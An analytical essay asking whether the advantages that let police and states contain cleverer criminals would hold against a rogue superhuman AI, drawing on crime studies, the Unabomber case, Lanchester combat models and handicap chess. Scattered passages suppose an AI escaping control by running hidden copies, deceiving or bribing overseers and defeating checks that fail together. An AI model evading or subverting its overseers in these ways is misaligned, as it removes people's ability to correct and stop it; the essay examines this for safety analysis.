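# How weaker institutions contain smarter adversaries, and whether the same advantages would hold against superhuman AI

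## Why being smarter than the police is rarely enough

Police forces, security services and states regularly constrain people who are more intelligent than the officers who deal with them. A detective of ordinary ability can catch a cleverer suspect who planned the crime carefully, because the detective has colleagues, a fingerprint database, a warrant and as many months as the case takes. Meanwhile, the suspect has to eat, sleep somewhere and avoid serious mistakes. This now matters for AI because developers are building systems that already exceed the best humans at some kinds of intellectual work, and nobody is certain that such systems will always follow instructions. Similar advantages might let people contain these systems too.

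Containment means keeping an adversary within set limits, or stopping it soon after it crosses them, without needing its consent. The defender is the institution that does the containing, together with its staff, tools and allies. The adversary is the person, group or AI system it is trying to contain. A burglar whom the police arrest a week after the burglary counts as contained. That is good enough for burglary, but it would not be for a harm that nobody can repair.

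The capability gap is how far the adversary exceeds the defender in planning and problem-solving. Its size depends on who counts as the defender, since a suspect can be well ahead of the officer who questions him but far behind the police force that employs the officer. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the instructions of those responsible for it and outside their control. Superhuman AI is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at most cognitive work that matters in a conflict. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not meet this definition.

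### Five advantages

Defenders owe their success against clever people mainly to these advantages:

- Numbers and material. A defender can usually bring more people, vehicles and money to a confrontation than the adversary can, and can replace what it loses. Twenty officers can surround a house with one man in it and go home at the end of their shift, whereas the man inside has nobody to relieve him.
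- Surveillance. Cameras, registers, informants and routine paperwork show the defender where people are and what they have done, often before anyone has a reason to look. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner's address from the number plate, and a fine arrives in the post.
- Legal authority. The law permits the defender to do things that it forbids to everyone else, and it obliges third parties to help. A bank clerk who receives a court order will freeze a customer's account without ever having met the customer or the judge.
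- Infrastructure. People depend on electricity, payments, telephone networks and roads, and the defender either runs these services or can instruct the companies that do. A traveller with an excellent plan for leaving the country still has to get past a passport desk.
- Prior position. The defender was there first and arranged the surroundings to suit itself. A burglar arrives in a town that already has locks, alarms, a police station and neighbours who know one another by sight.

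None of these requires any particular officer to be clever. Their common feature is close to what the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, called infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into everyday life and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. He contrasted it with despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. A state can have much of one and little of the other. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but only if his agents could catch that person. Leaders of a modern democracy cannot have a person killed on a whim, but their state taxes income at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850 without the consent of the taxpayer or his neighbours and kin. It also stores information about everyone and can enforce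 its will "within the day almost anywhere in its domains".

Containment rests mostly on infrastructural power. A fugitive could often escape an emperor by going far enough away. To escape a modern state, he also has to avoid receiving a payslip, using a bank account, having a phone in his own name and passing through a border crossing, and avoiding all of these can itself draw attention.

Mann lists several old techniques behind this reach: centrally coordinated division of labour; literacy, which lets officials send fixed messages and record legal obligations; coinage and standard weights and measures; and fast movement of messages, people and goods. The advantages of the police draw on most of these. Division of labour and fast transport let a large force put twenty officers outside one house. Written records let the police accumulate surveillance over decades and let a judge send an order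 to a clerk in another city.

Mann also describes limits on state power that matter for AI. He writes that infrastructurally strong states are strong against individuals and weaker groups, but that capitalist democracies are feeble against the dominant groups in their own societies. Lone suspects are therefore the easy case, and the police's track record comes largely from lone suspects and small gangs. He adds that none of the techniques belongs to the state alone, because they spread through society. An adversary that can keep records, divide its labour and communicate quickly can use them too.

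### The officer and the institution

A suspect can outwit every officer he meets and still be caught, because a police force has advantages that its individual officers lack. It pools what its members know, so a fingerprint examiner, an accountant and a patrolman who remembers a van can together reach a conclusion that none of them would have reached alone. It keeps records, so a print from a burglary ten years ago is still on file when the same burglar leaves another. It also outlasts individual people, so it can continue a search for many years. The FBI spent nearly two decades looking for the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

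To take some invented numbers, suppose a fugitive gets past any single check, whether a patrol, an identity check or a curious landlord, 95 times in 100. If the checks are independent, his chance of getting past fifty of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 8 per cent, so he will probably be caught even though he is more able than everyone who checks him. But if he gets past each check 99.9 per cent of the time, his chance of passing all fifty rises to about 95 per cent. And if one trick, such as a flawless false identity, defeats all the checks together, then fifty checks are no more likely to catch him than one, and even the original fugitive goes free 95 times in 100.

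The success of police against brilliant criminals tells us less about containing superhuman AI than it seems to. A brilliant criminal who goes to prison was up against an organisation of thousands of people with laboratories, archives and the cooperation of banks and telephone companies. He was more capable than the detective but far less capable than the organisation. Such cases show that an organisation can contain someone more capable than any of its members, but not yet that it can contain an adversary more capable than the whole organisation, which a superhuman AI could be. An AI adversary could also work like an organisation, because many copies of one model can run at once, divide a task among themselves and share their notes, and none of them retires. Both sides would then have pooled knowledge, records and endurance.

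*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) gives a reason to think that the difference is more than one of degree. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental abilities. His example of an unequal relation that still works is the central bank. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, judge the bankers' testimony and replace the leadership. These checks are largely independent. A bank that explains its reasoning badly still has to answer questions, and its governor can still lose the job. Rost expects the checks to weaken together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves.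 The fifty checks in the fugitive example would then act more like a single check.

Rost is writing about an AI system that people have given authority and that at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so his argument applies only in part to a rogue AI. He also doesn't indicate how large the gap must be. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain the checks, so their failure is partly a matter of definition. Some means of containment don't require such evaluation. An engineer can cut the power to a data centre without understanding what its computers are doing, but somebody has to know when to cut it, and Rost's worry applies to that decision.

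Intelligence may also be the wrong thing to compare. Heads of government are seldom the smartest people in their countries. They are powerful because millions of people follow their instructions, and an AI system could be superb at mathematics without having that kind of authority. This is a fair objection to equating intelligence with power, but a much weaker one to the view that intelligence is one strong source of power among several, particularly since the human evidence covers a narrow range of intelligence. People may differ from one another far less than a superhuman system would differ from all of them.

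### Where AI stands in late 2026

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems were ahead of the best humans in parts of mathematics and probably in parts of cyber work, but nobody had shown that they were ahead in every field. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's Claude model. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he has said that Claude often "outpaced" him, according to IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The main evidence on cyber work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences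 and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Noam Brown of OpenAI claims only that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". The blogger thezvi quotes that claim in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and says the model has "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks models are no longer held back from greatly surpassing people in every field by a lack of intelligence, but by a lack of specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Brown and Wang both work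 for companies that build these models, and Wang's claim is partly a forecast.

The Riemann proof gives defenders some encouragement because it shows that a less capable party can sometimes verify the work of a more capable one without understanding it. The proof runs to 17 million lines, and no human yet fully understands it, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, cited by IBTimes. Yet people established within a day that it was correct. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, and confirmed the result with several independently written checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain that they ran these checkers on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Mathematics makes such verification unusually easy because it has an exact standard for a valid step, whereas a police officer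 has no such standard for deciding whether a payment or a message is innocent.

The cyber result is more worrying for defenders, but the models faced an institution's equipment without its staff. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network and no human or AI responded to intrusions, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, during which a team on duty might have noticed something. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security operations team, though he also called it a significant step up.

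One view is that the five advantages would weaken only gradually against an adversary smarter than the whole institution, because intelligence alone does not supply bodies, electricity or legal standing. Another is that they would collapse once the gap grew large enough, because the adversary could turn the institution's own people, records and machines against it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* expresses a related fear of losing control.

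## How much intelligence helps a person evade the authorities

The belief that police routinely contain clever people comes largely from cases in which the police succeeded. The average IQ score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) reports that known offenders average about 8 points below the mean. Less intelligent people may commit more crimes, but they may also be easier to catch, in which case police records leave out many of the cleverest offenders. Criminologists call this second explanation the differential detection hypothesis.

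### Do cleverer offenders get away with more?

To test this hypothesis, researchers need offenders whom the police don't know about, and they usually find them by asking people in confidence what they have done. Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, studied 13-year-olds from the Dunedin Study, which follows about a thousand people born in one New Zealand city in the early 1970s. They compared children whom the police had detected in delinquent acts with children who admitted to a similar amount and seriousness of delinquency but were unknown to the police. If clever delinquents escape detection, the unknown children should have had higher IQs. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both scored significantly below children with no history of delinquency. Selective detection therefore did not explain why delinquents in this cohort had low scores.

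That is good evidence about 13-year-olds but weak evidence about skilled adult criminals. Few children that age plan their offences carefully, and chance may largely determine which shoplifters the police hear about. A comparison of small groups can also miss a modest advantage from intelligence.

Later American research did find an advantage. It used Add Health, a national survey that has followed thousands of teenagers into adulthood and in which they report their offences and arrests. Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, found that people with higher verbal intelligence were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. Yun, Cheong and Walsh (2013), in *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents*, found that young people who did well at school were less likely to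 be arrested, even after allowing for their self-control and the delinquency they reported. Neither study shows that they avoided arrest by planning better. Add Health measures verbal ability with a vocabulary test in which the interviewer reads out a word and the respondent picks the matching picture. Someone who does well on it may also have educated parents, live on a street that the police seldom patrol, or know how to talk to an officer.

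Any estimate of how much intelligence helps people evade the police has to account for how often they offend. *Inhibition deficits of serious delinquent boys of low intelligence* (2007) compared 39 low-IQ boys with 149 higher-IQ boys, all serious delinquents in Pittsburgh, and found that the low-IQ boys committed more delinquent acts and were more impulsive. A boy who commits more offences gives the police more chances to catch him, even if each offence carries the same risk for everyone. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, a five-year follow-up, has the same problem. It found that youths with lower estimated IQs had more felony rearrests, but the brighter youths may have offended less, or the police may have caught them less often when they did offend.

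Both explanations are probably right, though not equally important. In *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams accepts that some evidence shows cleverer criminals evading arrest more often, but he thinks clever people seldom appear in crime statistics mainly because they commit fewer crimes. They tend to have more self-control, foresee consequences better and have other ways of getting what they want. If so, the police seldom face the people who would be best at evading them, because those people usually have good reasons to obey the law, which a rogue AI might not have.

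### Offenders with very high IQs

Most of these studies contain too few exceptionally intelligent people to show how well such people evade the law. Oleson (2016), *Criminal Genius*, compares 465 people with IQs of 130 or more, whose average was 148.7, with 756 students on a distance-learning course, whose average was 115.4. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people in the top 0.1 per cent of IQ scores, and the others came from elite universities and from British and American prisons. Both groups reported in a questionnaire which of 72 offences they had committed, from abusing work privileges to homicide, and whether each had led to an arrest or a conviction. Oleson also interviewed 44 of the high-IQ group.

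For 50 of the 72 offences, a larger share of the high-IQ group than of the comparison group admitted to the offence. The high-IQ group also reported significantly fewer convictions per offence, as Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* notes. For eight kinds of violent or dangerous behaviour, Oleson and Chappell found that the high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests, but fewer convictions. Marvelli (2017), an FBI intelligence analyst who reviewed *Criminal Genius*, writes however that high-IQ offenders were arrested at a lower rate. Both can be true if he means arrests per offence across all 72 offences, because a group that commits more crimes can have more arrests in total but fewer per crime. The results for violent or dangerous behaviour suggest that some of the high-IQ group's advantage came after arrest, perhaps from better lawyers or a more respectable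 manner, rather than from being hard to find.

These results are too weak to support an estimate of how much a high IQ helps. Oleson included prisoners in his high-IQ group but not in the comparison group, which probably raised the amount of crime that the high-IQ group reported. He gathered the two sets of answers about seven years apart. He inferred some people's IQ scores from their education, occupation or results on other tests. The comparison group also had well above average IQs, so the study cannot show how very clever offenders differ from typical ones. People who join high-IQ societies may also be unusual in ways unrelated to intelligence.

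Another problem is that the list includes copying copyrighted material and misreporting income on a tax form, which police rarely investigate. A group that commits more of these offences will have fewer convictions per offence even if its members take no special care to avoid being caught. Schwartz (2015) points out that a single general measure of crime can hide such differences.

Self-report is the only practical way to learn about undetected crime. It generally agrees with official statistics on ordinary offences, but it is least reliable for the extreme cases that matter most here. According to Quartz, one of Oleson's interviewees claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders. The authorities failed badly to contain him if this was true, but if he was boasting, his claim makes high-IQ criminals look more successful than they are. Oleson and Chappell found that offenders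 with higher IQs reported committing more homicides, robberies and kidnappings, but these crimes are so rare that a few claims like his could have a large effect on the correlations.

Oleson suggests that offending might be common at both ends of the IQ range. Joseph Schwartz also found slightly more crime in the highest IQ category, but told Quartz that it was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores. Very clever people do commit crimes and probably escape punishment somewhat more often, but the evidence doesn't show that they can escape it whenever they like.

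### The Unabomber

Theodore Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The FBI, the postal inspectors and the ATF formed a joint task force in 1979, which grew to more than 150 full-time staff and took about 17 years to find him.

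Kaczynski built his bombs from scrap and parts he made himself, so investigators could not trace them to a shop. He planted false clues. He chose victims he had no personal connection to, so investigators could not find him by looking into the victims' enemies. After a witness saw him placing a bomb in Salt Lake City in 1987, he stopped for six years. His cabin had no electricity or telephone and he had few dealings with anyone, so he left little of the paperwork that modern states usually use to find people.

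Ted Kaczynski's ability helped him evade capture for longer, although it is hard to say how much longer. Few of his precautions required a gifted mathematician. A patient person of ordinary intelligence who was willing to live alone in the woods could have taken most of them. They also required him to give up a career, company and most modern comforts, and to make his bombs slowly by hand. The authorities failed to contain him for 17 years, but the life he led to avoid them also limited the harm he could do.

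A tip from his brother led the FBI to Kaczynski. In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word essay against industrial society. The heads of the FBI and the Justice Department recommended publication, partly in the hope that a reader would recognise the author. The *Washington Post* printed the essay that September. Kaczynski's sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, already suspected him. His brother David read the essay, recognised its ideas and phrasing, and gave the FBI old letters and papers for comparison. The similarities analysts found helped persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. In April 1996 agents arrested Kaczynski at the cabin, where they also found another bomb ready to post.

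The task force caught Kaczynski without out-planning him. It put his writing in front of a very large number of people, one of whom had known him since childhood, and it had the staff and legal powers to act on that person's tip. Tips have also exposed many terrorist plots. But this tip depended on Kaczynski's choice to seek readers, and he might have stayed free for much longer without them. An adversary with no family and no need for an audience would not give investigators the same opening, although an AI system's developers might recognise its habits in something it had written.

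### The offenders missing from the record

Kaczynski is a famous example of a brilliant criminal whom the police caught, but one whom nobody ever identified cannot become a famous example. Because of this selection problem, a list of captured geniuses shows that capture is possible but not how often it happens, since the list omits everyone who got away. Counts of spies have the same problem because they include only the spies somebody discovered.

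Clearance rates give a better idea of how often police solve crimes. In the United States, police clear a crime when they arrest and charge someone and hand the case to prosecutors, or when something outside their control, such as the suspect's death, prevents an arrest. FBI figures for 2022 show that police cleared about 52 per cent of murders, 41 per cent of aggravated assaults, 26 per cent of rapes, 23 per cent of robberies and 12 per cent of property crimes. Clearance rates were poor that year, and the rate for murder recovered to about 58 per cent in 2023. Courts punished someone for a smaller share of crimes than police cleared, because not every clearance leads to a conviction.

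Police also never hear about many crimes. In the government's 2022 victim survey, victims said that they or someone else had reported about 42 per cent of violent crimes. Police cleared about 37 per cent of the violent crimes they recorded. Multiplying these figures suggests that roughly 15 per cent of violent crimes are cleared, but this is an approximation because the survey and the police statistics cover somewhat different offences.

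Such low rates are compatible with the police eventually catching most persistent offenders. If each crime carries an independent 15 per cent risk of being caught, someone who commits ten has about an 80 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If a cleverer offender halves the risk to 7.5 per cent, his chance of being caught is 54 per cent over ten crimes and 90 per cent over thirty. Ability therefore delays capture for someone who keeps offending, as it did for Kaczynski. Someone who needs to succeed only once raises his chance of escaping from 85 to 92.5 per cent, and this is the chance that matters when the harm cannot be repaired.

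The real risk of capture varies between people and crimes, and is not independent from one crime to the next. Someone who has escaped ten times is probably better at it than average, or commits crimes that are harder to solve, so his next crime carries less risk than the calculation assumes. People can also escape without being clever. A thief can take a bicycle from an unwatched street without a plan, and the police may never look for him. People often escape because there is no witness, camera or officer with time to investigate. The premise that institutions routinely contain clever people is therefore only partly right. Institutions catch many of those who persist, but they miss a large share of individual crimes, including crimes by people of no special ability.

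### Whether intelligence brings power

Kaczynski could hide from the authorities but could not stop them from looking for him. To be safe from containment, an adversary would need power over the institutions trying to contain it, and intelligence may not provide that power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that it mostly doesn't. He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, a common definition, then Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive and Stalin perhaps the most intelligent who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people plainly don't have the most of it.

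Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, he argues, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet a country with many people like him built an empire. Patel infers that intelligence does more for groups than for the individuals who have it. He also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ predicts the success of nations better than the income of individuals, though prosperity can also raise test scores through better schooling and health. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody. He does not deny that an AI could seek power or acquire a politician's skills, but he claims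 that training it to excel at work such as coding does not automatically make it do either.

Swedish military records allow a partial check, because for decades the army tested nearly all young men at about 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, 2018) linked the tests of 1.3 million men to their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher in cognitive ability than about 83 per cent of the population, equivalent to an IQ of roughly 114. About one man in six scored at least as high. When cognitive ability was combined with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence, male managers with a better combination than the median large-company chief executive outnumbered large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) used the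 same military tests and found that elected politicians were more able on average than the people they represented.

These results support Patel's view that intelligence is far from sufficient for power. But they also support a commenter on his essay who doubted that someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Intelligence may look unimportant among people partly because people differ so little in it, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose the correlation between ability and success is r in a whole population, and we study a group in which the standard deviation of ability is only a fraction u of the population's. Under the usual assumptions of a straight-line relationship with even scatter, the correlation in that group is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²). A correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28 if the group varies half as much as the population. An extra point of ability still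 brings the same average gain, but other differences, such as luck and family connections, account for more of who succeeds.

We cannot infer from this what would happen far above the human range, where there are no data. Each further increase in ability might bring as much power as the last, or less, or more. The Swedish tests are particularly unhelpful here because the top score on their nine-point scale covered about 4 per cent of men, so they did not separate the very able from geniuses. Using them to predict what a superhuman AI could do, in either direction, is guesswork.

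Patel's critics also think an AI could avoid the dependence on other people that keeps clever humans weak. A long reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that humans must combine the talents of many people to achieve anything complicated, so power goes to whoever can direct those people. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies could supply the talents themselves, and might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. This is a serious objection to reasoning from lone geniuses such as Trevithick. But while copies could replace colleagues and advisers, they would not by themselves bring a legal right to give orders, control of a factory or the trust of a bank. The reply partly acknowledges this when it says such systems will gain control of the physical world only if somebody gives them the opportunity.

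Patel's own forecast includes one such opportunity. An automated firm that outcompeted its rivals would have legally acquired customers, money, contracts and employees who followed its instructions. If the AI systems running it later went rogue, they would already have much of the authority that Patel says intelligence alone does not confer.

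## Numbers and material against skill: combat models and chess handicaps

How much skill it takes to overcome a larger force depends on how the two sides meet. A very good fighter might beat twenty officers who have to come through a narrow door one at a time, but he will probably lose if they can all reach him at once, even if he is much better than any of them. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for these two kinds of fight, and M. Osipov did similar work independently in Russia.

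### Lanchester's laws

Lanchester's linear law describes a fight made up of separate duels, like a clash between two lines of spearmen. A side's fighting strength is then its numbers multiplied by its effectiveness, meaning how quickly each of its members puts enemies out of action. A side outnumbered ten to one needs members ten times as effective to match its enemy.

His square law describes a fight in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Let D be the number of defenders and p the effectiveness of each, and let A and q be the same quantities for the adversaries. Each side loses people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

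dD/dt = −qA and dA/dt = −pD

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that pD² − qA² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, the defenders cannot fall to zero first, so they win. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs a hundred times the effectiveness to match its opponent. Being outnumbered ten to one hurts the adversaries in two ways, because ten defenders shoot at each of them and nine in ten defenders have nobody shooting at them.

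Suppose ten adversaries, each twenty times as effective as an officer, fight a hundred officers. In a series of duels, the adversaries lose one person for every twenty officers, so they win with five people left. In an open gunfight, the officers start with a strength of 100², or 10,000, against the adversaries' 20 × 10², or 2,000, so the officers win with about 89 left.

The adversaries could still win the gunfight by splitting the officers up. MacKay shows that dividing an opposing force into N equal groups and fighting them one at a time cuts its strength N-fold. If the ten adversaries fight the officers in groups of ten, one group at a time, the officers' strength falls to 1,000, and the adversaries win with about seven people left. Clever criminals often do something similar. A hacker who phones a new employee and pretends to be from the IT department has to fool only that person, even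 if the company employs thousands. Police radios and shared databases counter this by letting an officer who notices something odd bring in the rest of the force.

Numbers also count for less when the defender can't see its target. Artillery firing blindly into a wood follows the linear law, and MacKay adds that the fire becomes proportionally less effective as the people in the wood spread out. An ambush is even worse for the larger side, because the hidden side can aim while the visible side can only fire at the general area. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) credits this mixed model to Deitchman. If ten hidden gunmen face a hundred officers of equal skill, the model predicts an even fight when an officer's blind fire hits any given gunman one five-hundredth as often as aimed fire would. If it hits less often than that, the gunmen win. A rogue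 AI on computers that nobody has identified would have the same kind of advantage, and the defender would gain more by finding those computers than by hiring more staff.

A large force may also be unable to use all its members. MacKay considers a few very effective fighters among a huge number of weaker enemies. The few always have a target, but the many get in one another's way, so the early stages of the battle follow something closer to the linear law even in the open. Cyber defence often has this problem, since a thousand extra police officers can do little to repel an intrusion into a network that only a dozen people know how to run.

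Historical battles don't fit either law well. MacKay reports that when analysts let the exponent on numbers vary, they get very different values for different battles, and he concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. One analysis of a range of battles that he cites implies an exponent of about 0.7. With that exponent, a side outnumbered ten to one would need only about five times the effectiveness to match its opponent. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, however, concluded from the wars of his own time that even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an army twice the size of his.

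The many animal species that fight in groups provide another test. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes between a series of duels, in which individual ability may decide the outcome, and battles in which several members of the larger group attack an isolated opponent, in which group size can matter disproportionately. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews quantitative studies and finds that larger groups usually win. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out over more ground, and the more dispersed groups were less likely to win. Large police forces have a similar difficulty when an investigation crosses several districts, although their officers can communicate by phone.

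Neither of Lanchester's laws accounts for deception or bribery. Both assume that the two sides know they are fighting, and that people leave the fight only when an enemy puts them out of action. An adversary who convinces the officers that the house is empty doesn't have to fight any of them, and one who bribes an officer moves that officer to his own side. The equations also predict a definite winner, whereas contest functions allow for luck by converting resources and effectiveness into each side's chance of winning.

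### Crowds against champions

Catching a clever person mostly requires thinking rather than shooting, and extra people help with that only if the institution can combine what they know. Chess offers a test of this, because organisers have several times let thousands of people vote on each move against a champion.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of more than 50,000 people. The game took four months and 62 moves, and Kasparov wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other. About 25 years later, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand needed only 24 moves to beat 68,969 people (Green, *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*). But in 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew with a team of more than 143,000 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

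Voting pools skill by cancelling out random mistakes. Suppose there are two plausible moves and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better one. A majority of a thousand voters will then be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't correct errors that most voters share. If the worse move looks more attractive, so that each voter has only a 45 per cent chance of choosing correctly, the majority will almost always be wrong.

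Anand won by exploiting an error that the crowd shared. On the fourteenth move the crowd captured a pawn with its queen, a move that also defended one of its own pawns and attacked another of Anand's. The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024) calls this a superficial choice, because it let Anand begin a crushing attack on the king. He had picked a murky opening in which amateurs were likely to go wrong in the same way. A superhuman adversary might be very good at finding the mistakes that a whole institution is prone to make. If so, adding staff with the same training would not help much.

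Good organisation made the 1999 team far stronger than its average member. The organisers recruited four young players to recommend moves, partly because Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier team that voted over the internet. One of the four, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, collected suggestions from a public message board, and the refutations people had found, into a single tree of analysis. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, even when the other three advisers agreed on a different move.

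This arrangement made the team depend heavily on Krush. On move 54, the voters chose a losing move she recommended, although another adviser had suggested one that would have kept the draw. On move 58, her recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up, and the voters chose a worse move, though the game was probably already lost.

Carlsen's opponents had five coaches, all much weaker than he was, and 24 hours for each vote. Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* notes that the game used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The team nearly lost a piece on the fifth move, when a blunder won 35 per cent of the vote and came within about 700 votes of being chosen. The players cast 508,000 votes, about 16,000 a move, so most of the 143,000 did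 not vote on a typical move.

Some voters may have used a computer. The 1999 team openly consulted chess programs, though the programs of the time were poor at the kind of ending that game reached. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat Carlsen, and a few thousand people copying its moves could have swung a close vote. The narrow escape on the fifth move suggests that most voters were not copying a program, at least early on. But if enough did so later, the draw is partly evidence of how strong chess programs are.

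These games suggest that a well-organised crowd of amateurs can sometimes play about as well as the best individual in the world. That is encouraging for a defender, especially one that only needs to contain the adversary, for which a draw is enough. But Carlsen is human, and nobody would expect the same crowd to draw with a modern chess program.

### Playing without a queen

Chess players have long used handicaps to make games between unequal players interesting. In a game at material odds, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. The results give a rough estimate of how much extra skill makes up for the missing pieces.

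Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when the player does worse. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect to score 0.5 each. A player rated 200 points higher expects about 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher about 0.91, or ten points for every one that the opponent scores. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a master has a rating of about 2200, an international master about 2400 and most grandmasters more than 2500. Carlsen has been in the 2800s. The ratings compare players only within the pool in which they have played, and they are unreliable for very large gaps.

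titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes an experiment in which the writer, a casual player with a rating of about 1100, played the program Stockfish. He gives Stockfish a rating of 3549, so the formula puts his chance in an even game at about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten.

He did it mainly by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces whenever he could. Conventionally, a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, so he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30 per cent advantage. After they had exchanged all their bishops and knights, he had 27 to Stockfish's 18, a 50 per cent advantage. The position was also simpler, so Stockfish had fewer ways to trick him. A defender with more resources can often do the same by restricting what the adversary can do, even if the restrictions also hurt the defender.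 For example, closing an airport inconveniences thousands of travellers, but it rules out most of the clever ways a fugitive might catch a flight.

Smaller handicaps helped him much less. He won about half his games when Stockfish gave up two bishops, needed about 50 games to win one when it gave up a rook, and lost every game when it gave up only a knight. A rook starts in a corner and usually has little to do until late in the game, so for much of each game Stockfish played without one, he was in effect playing it on equal terms. Like the rook, a police force's reserves are useless if the adversary has finished before they arrive.

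Material also helps strong players more than weak ones. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player at about international master level, but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children blunder away pieces so often that starting with one more makes little difference. Similarly, an agency that mishandles half its evidence would probably gain less from a bigger budget than a competent one would.

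titotal's target is an analogy by Robert Miles, who compares humanity's position against an artificial general intelligence to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles argues that nobody needs to work out the grandmaster's moves to know that the amateur will lose. titotal replies that the same reasoning would predict that Stockfish beats him without a queen, which it doesn't. He accepts that his games cannot tell us what the equivalent of a queen would be in a conflict with an AI. But he thinks that some imbalance in resources will defeat any level of intelligence.

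That may be right, but Stockfish was a poor test of how large the imbalance has to be. It looks for the best move against an opponent who also plays the best moves. Without a queen, it is losing to such an opponent whatever it does, so it has little basis for choosing the move that would most confuse an amateur. Several people working independently of the main developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since adapted it to exploit human weaknesses in handicap play. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that these versions were trained using a model of how people typically play.

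Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports a test of these programs on 29 November 2025. Seventeen players with ratings from 1900 to 2463 played 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Wins and draws earned prize money. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

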